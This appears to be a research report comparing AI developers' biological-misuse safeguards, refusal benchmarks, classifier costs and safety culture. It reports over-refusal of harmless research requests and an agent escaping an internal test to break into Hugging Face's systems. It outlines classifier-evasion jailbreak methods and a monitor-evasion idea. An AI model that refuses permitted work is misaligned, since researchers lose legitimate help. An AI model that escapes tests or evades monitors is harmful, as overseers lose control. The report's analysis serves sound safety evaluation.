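Opus 5.5 comes out ahead only when the weight on hazardous requests exceeds about 69%, where answering one hazardous request counts as much as refusing about 2.2 harmless ones. That ratio seems low for a request that could contribute to a pandemic, but it would be much higher in real use, because users send far more harmless requests than hazardous ones. If one biology request in 1,000 were hazardous and the models behaved as they did in the test, answering a hazardous request would have to be about 2,200 times as bad as refusing a harmless one for Opus to come out ahead. This figure exaggerates the case against Opus, because a smaller share of ordinary users' questions are borderline than of BioTIER's. Any developer that sets a filter has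 to weigh these two errors against each other, and Anthropic and SpaceXAI seem to have weighed them differently.

Broad filters also interfere with tests outside biology. When a safety filter flagged an API request to Claude Fable 5, the user got a refusal unless they had turned on a fallback to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis saw this fallback on roughly 8% of tasks in its index of general ability. An evaluator who counted refusals as failures would have given Anthropic's model a lower capability score because of its safeguards.

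### What counts as harmful

Someone has to decide which requests in a paired test are harmful, and developers may disagree. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 with 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set repeats the same kind of task for three proteins: a harmless human one, one from a serious pathogen, and one from the most tightly controlled pathogens or toxins. They call the last group dual-use because the requests have a legitimate research purpose but the knowledge could also help someone cause harm. Another 15 requests, outside these sets, are explicitly harmful.

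The results for four developers' models differ greatly depending on which group the tester treats as harmful:

| Model | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | Explicitly harmful refused | J with dual-use | J with explicitly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
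| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |

Gemini ranks last of the four if a good model should refuse dual-use research, but second if it should refuse only explicitly harmful requests. It could clearly detect danger when the request stated it, so its low refusal rate on dual-use research may reflect either a decision to help with research on dangerous proteins or a failure to detect risks that the request doesn't state.

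Counting only refusals also hides part of Gemini's policy. Gemini gave partial answers with caveats to 64.3% of the dual-use requests and fully complied with 16.2%. Grok 4.20 fully complied with the same share but refused almost five times as many requests as Gemini. Weidener and colleagues count partial answers separately because such answers can still contain useful procedures, so Gemini's caveats don't make its answers safe.

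Claude's refusals seem to depend more on the type of task than on a judgement of each request. For harmless human proteins, the four Claude models together refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. For the serious pathogens in the middle group, they refused 35% of requests for data-analysis code and 100% of all other requests. They cited safety policy as the reason for 99.8% of refusals. This pattern fits a filter with a few standard refusals, though the test can't show exactly how Anthropic built it.

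Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of harmless requests, and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Weidener and colleagues call this change a regression, not a safety improvement, because both versions refused every dual-use request. This is a fair criticism of the effect on researchers. But the test could not have detected better resistance to jailbreaks, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request made without one. Weidener and colleagues also work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and treat refusals mainly as an obstacle to automated research, which may make them less sympathetic to caution.

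The two biology benchmarks give very different over-refusal rates for the same models. GPT-5.5 answered at least about 98% of BioTIER's harmless prompts but refused 57.9% of RefusalBench's. Opus 4.7 refused 21.3% of the harmless prompts in BioTIER and 76.6% in RefusalBench. RefusalBench covers only protein design and related computing tasks, while BioTIER covers much more of biology. An over-refusal rate should therefore be reported with its topic, just as an attack success rate should.

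Developers' rules differ even for requests that SecureBio considers hazardous. Marshall and colleagues found that only 10 of their 398 hazardous requests drew a refusal from every model in at least seven of ten tries. Claude models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Most of the 52 models answered one group of hazardous prompts, whose subject SecureBio keeps secret, every time. Marshall and colleagues see this as a shared blind spot, but developers may instead have judged the subject less dangerous than SecureBio does.

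### How developers classified biological risk

Leading developers assess how much each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and their own rules tie stronger safeguards to higher levels of risk. A company can therefore follow its rules and still release a model with lighter safeguards than its competitors'. Three of the four models that SecureBio retested in July 2026 had these classifications:

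| Model | Developer's judgement | Consequence for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons | Protections equivalent to Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | "High" capability in biology and chemistry | OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against severe harm before release |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below both the alert threshold and the critical level | No safeguards triggered by the critical level, but Google deployed some anyway |

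Anthropic introduced stricter protections, including classifiers, with Claude Opus 4 and calls them AI Safety Level 3. It judged that Opus 4.8 did not reach its next threshold, which concerns help for experts and new kinds of biological weapons. Marshall and colleagues summarise the other three companies' judgements but give none for xAI's Grok 4.20. xAI still clearly restricted biology, since Grok 4.20 refused most of the hazardous requests.

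Google's rules centre on Critical Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody mitigates it. A lower alert threshold gives Google time to prepare before a model reaches the critical level. Each critical level has its own mitigation approach and recommended security level, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

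Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains the classification. Google found that the model could give highly accurate and actionable information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that its instructions for critical stages were not new, complete or detailed enough to significantly help attackers with low to medium resources. Google said it continued to deploy mitigations in this area. The card also reports almost no change in unjustified refusals compared with Gemini 3 Pro, so Google also measured whether it was keeping refusals of borderline requests low.

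These classifications fit the May results fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI had put their models in classes that called for strong safeguards, and both refused more of SecureBio's hazardous requests than Gemini did. By July, however, Gemini refused more than GPT-5.5, so a model's formal class was a poor guide to its protection a few months after release.

### Honest judgement or low priority

Google may have chosen lighter safeguards because it honestly judged Gemini to be less dangerous. How much AI models help would-be attackers is uncertain. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which help from mid-2025 models produced no statistically significant overall improvement in novices' laboratory work, though there were signs that it helped with some steps and the trial had limited power. A company that reads such evidence cautiously could reasonably decide not to block students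 and scientists. It could also disagree with Anthropic about whether the public should have access to dual-use research while caring just as much about preventing an attack.

The judgement may instead reflect how much priority Google gave to safety. Google wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and stood to gain commercially from a low classification. The companies also set different standards of proof. Anthropic applied stronger protections because its model could plausibly help people with basic training, while Google looked for significant help and found that some steps were missing. These standards could lead to different conclusions about the same model. Whether to act on plausible harm or wait for stronger evidence is partly a scientific question, but safety culture would also influence the decision.

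Google's risk classification does not explain where it put its filters. Google treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one class, and it rated the model below the alert threshold there. Yet in FAR.AI's test, Google's API-level blocks stopped nearly all the technical biology requests and almost none of those about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. In cyber, FAR.AI saw no API-level blocks, even though Google DeepMind had found that the model reached the alert threshold, but not the critical level.

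There are legitimate reasons for this pattern. A biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, and a cyber filter would interfere with ordinary programming. Google may also have relied on other protections against cyber misuse, such as training the model to refuse. These reasons concern severity, interference with legitimate use, and product policy, so the low risk classification can't fully explain Gemini's weak results outside biology.

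The biology filter supports both readings. Google appears to have switched it on between May and July 2026, after rating the model below the critical level. This fits its statement in Google DeepMind (2025) that it applies mitigations before models reach critical thresholds. On 17 April, Google had also added a new type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas, so it may have been reconsidering lower levels of risk. But the model had been on sale since February, and competitors already had such filters. If the risk justified the filter in July, it probably justified one in February, unless Google had learned something new by then.

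An outside body could help separate the two readings by testing all four developers' models on the same biological tasks with safeguards turned off. If Gemini were much less helpful than Claude and GPT, Google's lower classification would look like a sound judgement about its model. If it were about equally helpful, the difference in classification would have to come from the companies' standards, and Google would need to explain why it required more evidence of danger than its competitors.

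## Evidence on what developers spent and how they are run

Developers' papers, bounty terms and survey answers give more direct evidence of what a company paid for its safeguards, and why, than attack success rates, which show neither. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the cost of a single defence.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic described its first classifier system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Staff wrote a "constitution" that set out harmful and permissible kinds of content, then used it to generate training examples for two classifiers, one to screen the user's input and one to screen the model's answer as it was written. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking the system. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), it added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it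 harder to deploy. Anthropic still used classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Attackers later got around this design by scattering a harmful request among harmless material, or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier couldn't recognise it. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a combined classifier that reads the answer together with the question, which took about 50% more compute to run. To reduce the compute needed, they then had a lighter classifier check everything and pass only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to a better one.

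| System | Running cost (first system = 1) | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 1 | 695,000 | 13 |
| Combined classifier | about 1.5 | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | about 0.3 | 569,000 | 5 |

A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that worked on more than five of eight questions about weapons, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The combined classifier had about half as many of these vulnerabilities per query as the original pair, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the combined classifier about one time in four.

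The final version first checks signals that the model already computes as it writes, which takes almost no extra compute. The whole system uses 40 times less compute than the combined classifier. If the original pair added 23% to the compute needed, the final version adds only about 1%. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none found an attack that made the model answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it also reported that experts working outside its bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for the previous version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

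The testers' 1,700 hours are about one person's working year. That time probably cost far less than the salaries and experiments of the paper's 29 authors, all at Anthropic.

In early 2025, a developer that ran such classifiers gave up a good deal of computing power for safety. A year later, Anthropic had better protection using roughly a twentieth as much computing power, so a strong score on jailbreak tests had become weaker evidence of continuing sacrifice. Competitors could also no longer plausibly blame computing demands for weak safeguards, although they would still have to build and test their own system.

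A model with an overall refusal rate of 0.05% may also refuse a few users much more often. In autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 refused between 43% and 63% of SecureBio's harmless biology prompts. Most people never ask such questions, so a company's filters can seriously obstruct biologists while barely raising its overall refusal rate.

### OpenAI's testing and the size of bounties

OpenAI's comparable work goes back at least to July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. Davies says his team at the UK's AI Security Institute found attacks on that product and on GPT-5, and worked with OpenAI to defend against them. The institute links the progress in biological safeguards to new layers of defence at several companies, and gives OpenAI's safety training and Anthropic's classifiers as examples.

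OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 is one of the few efforts whose cost outsiders can estimate. It used more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours, which would have cost at least $0.7 to $1.4 million at an assumed rental price of $1 to $2 an hour. This estimate excludes staff and the cost of running safeguards on every conversation.

Bounties are much smaller. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists a top reward of $35,000 at Anthropic for each new universal jailbreak. OpenAI ran a programme from April to June 2026 that offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to defeat GPT-5.5 on all five of the programme's biology questions. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products and xAI pays up to $20,000 for conventional security flaws, but neither pays for jailbreaks. A bounty's size is also a poor measure of spending, because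 a company whose safeguards hold may pay nothing, but it is better evidence that the company wants outsiders to look for jailbreaks.

OpenAI and Google look more alike in how they use outside testers. Both told the institute that they offer to pay testers and give them up to three weeks of continuous access before release, with higher usage limits than ordinary customers get. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment. If this work were the main cause of robustness, Google's models should have done about as well as OpenAI's in FAR.AI's test.

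### Spending that companies don't disclose

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its researchers often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered its 2026 survey, but xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

Yet xAI had clearly spent money on some protection, since someone had to build or buy the biology filter on Grok 4.5. Google apparently switched on a biology filter between May and July, but the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its reviewers may have had no chance to see the filter.

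Test results can therefore reveal investment that a company never announced. They are less useful for showing that a company spent nothing, since it may have paid for a defence that failed or wasn't ready.

A developer's public pledge to spend on safety is weaker evidence of investment than a record of what it spent. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. The technology site TNW reports that the company dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. The team's work had little to do with jailbreaks, but anyone who counted the pledge as spending would probably have overestimated OpenAI's investment in safety.

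### Whether more capable models are simply harder to jailbreak

If more capable models were naturally better at resisting attacks, the leading companies could have robust models without much safety work. UK AISI tested this idea with attacks from Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition. It compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31). This means that a linear relationship with capability, as measured by GPQA, accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness.

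*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou and colleagues, also reports minimal correlation between a model's robustness and its capability, its size, or the computing power it uses while answering. Both findings come from the same competition, so they don't count as two separate confirmations.

The estimate is also rough. If it covers about 20 models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.15 to 0.66, so capability might account for none of the variation or for more than 40% of it. The real uncertainty is larger because models from the same company tend to resemble each other. The competition also mostly tested whether agents broke rules set for them, so the relationship could be different for requests about weapons.

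The weak link between robustness and capability fits UK AISI's view that effort and resources matter most, because it makes capability a less likely explanation. But about 90% of the variation in robustness remains unexplained. Effort could account for some of it, but so could differences in training methods, product policy or familiarity with Gray Swan's attacks. The gap that Davies' team found between topics on a single model is stronger evidence for effort, because capability was the same in both cases.

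Capability can still help a developer defend its models, because classifiers are AI models too. Anthropic moved its classifiers from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the updated classifier alone cut running costs threefold. A company with better small models therefore gets more protection for the same money. But UK AISI points out that an attacker could converse with a very capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitor doesn't understand.

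### Governance grades and the jailbreak scores inside them

If robust safeguards come from a good safety culture, companies that do well on jailbreak tests should also do well in independent reviews of how they are run. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is one such review, in which seven experts graded nine companies in six areas using 37 indicators.

The order of the four companies in FAR.AI's test matches theirs there, except that FAR.AI could not separate the top two:

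| Developer | Overall grade | Current Harms | Governance and Accountability | Average without Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C− | 1.94 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | 0.54 |

Some of this agreement is circular, because the Current Harms grade already includes jailbreak results. Three of its nine indicators draw on tests of resistance to attack. One uses HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and another uses TrustLLM, a broad benchmark that includes jailbreaks. The third includes Agent Red Teaming, which tests agents against malicious use and prompt injection. It appears to be the benchmark that Zou and colleagues built from the 2025 competition.

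But the circularity doesn't produce the ranking. The overall score is the average of the six areas, so Current Harms counts for only a sixth. The table's last column excludes that area and averages the other five letter grades, using the institute's own conversion to numbers. The order stays the same. A little overlap remains, since the institute, for example, credits Anthropic's classifiers under existential safety and counts jailbreak bounties towards risk assessment.

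Governance and Accountability is the grade closest to safety culture. It covers a company's legal structure and whistleblower protections, includes no jailbreak tests, and also puts the four companies in the same order. But the gap in robustness is far larger than any difference the reviewers found in governance. Google DeepMind is only one step below OpenAI on this grade, whereas FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks for Google's model and none for OpenAI's.

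The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers judged that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's records on whistleblowing fell short of their policies. The institute warns that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on practices it can document.

### How little four companies can show

Four companies can be ranked in 24 different orders, so two unrelated rankings would agree perfectly one time in 24. FAR.AI's result is easier to match because Anthropic and OpenAI tied. Two of the 24 orders are consistent with it, so a random ranking would fit one time in 12.

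Trying several rankings makes a chance match more likely. If a researcher compared FAR.AI's result with five unrelated rankings, at least one would fit about 35% of the time. Even alphabetical order agrees with the institute's overall ranking on five of the six pairs of companies.

The index allows a comparison of a larger group, since seven of its nine companies have a score for Agent Red Teaming, where lower is better. OpenAI (41.5), Anthropic (44.5) and Google DeepMind (68.0) did best, while xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral scored between 75.8 and 90.9. The same three were the only ones of the seven to get better than an F for governance. If the two measures were unrelated, the chance of the same three companies leading on both would be 1 in 35.

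That is better evidence of a real association, but it doesn't identify the cause. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all release the weights of their leading models, and the index treats them as having no published safety framework. These companies differ from the leaders in many ways, so culture is only one of several possible explanations for their scores.

The result also depends on the choice of test, and HarmBench shows much less agreement between robustness and good governance. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max scored 0.99 on it, level with GPT-5.5 and above Claude Opus 4.7 (0.94), although Alibaba got a D− for governance. Grok 4.3 (0.91) beat Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.87).

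### Departures from the two best-scoring developers

In autumn 2026, staff left both Anthropic and OpenAI and publicly criticised how the companies handled safety. On 8 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. He had worked at both companies over the previous three years and said they cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon gave up his equity to leave, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss as self-interested.

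Neither company commented immediately. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Anthropic employee Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon that he and others there do worry that AI could kill everyone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That was a personal response, and TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that the company had not issued one.

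David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years. In an October essay, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and called for rigour like that of a nuclear plant (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

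Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that OpenAI works by trial and error, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response, and that this "guarantees periodic failures". Finding and patching jailbreaks is that kind of work. A company can become very good at it, and score well on jailbreak tests, without the caution that Robinson wants before a launch.

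Researchers who build a successful defence may still lose confidence in their employer. *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, the last-named author of the January 2026 classifier paper, resigned from Anthropic the next month, unable to reconcile the work with his values. His departure counts slightly against Anthropic. Jan Leike, another author of the classifier paper, had earlier left OpenAI, writing that safety culture there had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his move to Anthropic counts slightly in its favour.

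Resignations are an unfair way to compare companies, because a company with more safety staff has more people who could resign in protest. If 2% of safety staff resigned publicly each year, a company with 300 of them would average six public resignations a year, while one with ten would average one every five years. The lack of an equally prominent resignation at SpaceXAI is therefore not evidence of a better culture. Open disagreement can even be a healthy sign, since Hubinger and the two colleagues who agreed with Coxon evidently felt able to speak while still employed.

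The critics were mostly worried about a danger other than jailbreaks. Coxon feared that companies would build systems beyond human control, and a filter that stops customers from getting help with a weapon does little to prevent that. The departures are therefore consistent with the good jailbreak results, but they count against treating those results as evidence that safety comes first throughout the company.

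How managers treat warnings from staff is more direct evidence about culture, and one case at OpenAI looks bad. The Future of Life Institute describes reports that 12 employees flagged a user's ChatGPT conversations as an imminent risk and recommended telling the Canadian police. The company allegedly rejected the advice and only banned the account. The user opened a second account and, eight months after the ban, killed eight people. OpenAI first said the conversations had not met its threshold for a credible or imminent plan. Its chief executive later apologised, and the company made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible.

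### Motives other than culture

Even a company that cared only about revenue would have good reason to stop jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and a widely reported misuse of their models could alarm investors and business customers. A jailbreak had already led to government action that forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 off the market. The institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

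But commercial pressure also works against strong safeguards, especially in cyber, where broad filters would interfere with the coding work that brings in much of the revenue. The cyber protections at Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore somewhat better evidence that the companies prioritize safety than their biology filters are, because the cyber protections put more valuable business at risk.

Legal pressure is growing too. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they link to chatbots. Most of these cases concern self-harm, but they give any AI company a reason to keep records of careful safety work. A motive can explain why the four developers' results differ only if it is stronger at some companies than at others, so a law that applies equally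 to all four can't explain the differences by itself.

Reputation is a better explanation. Anthropic has long presented itself as the more responsible company, so an embarrassing jailbreak would damage its image more than it would damage SpaceXAI's. Outside rankings are designed to add to this reputational pressure. Future of Life Institute (2026) says its index is meant to make safety practices visible and so push companies towards higher standards. If that works, a company may improve its safeguards because it wants a good score. The public benefits whatever the motive, but the score is then weaker evidence of the company's values.

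Costly choices with little commercial reward are better evidence of those values. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It has also weakened its promise to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar promises. One of the institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined such commitments across the industry. Whether a company keeps such a promise is much stronger evidence of its priorities than jailbreak resistance is, because a pause would cost far more than a classifier that adds 1% to its computing bill.

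A company driven mainly by reputation would also tend to give the best protection to whatever outsiders measure. In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did, which he regards as a failure of OpenAI's internal monitoring. That summer, FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on OpenAI's public model produced no universal jailbreak.
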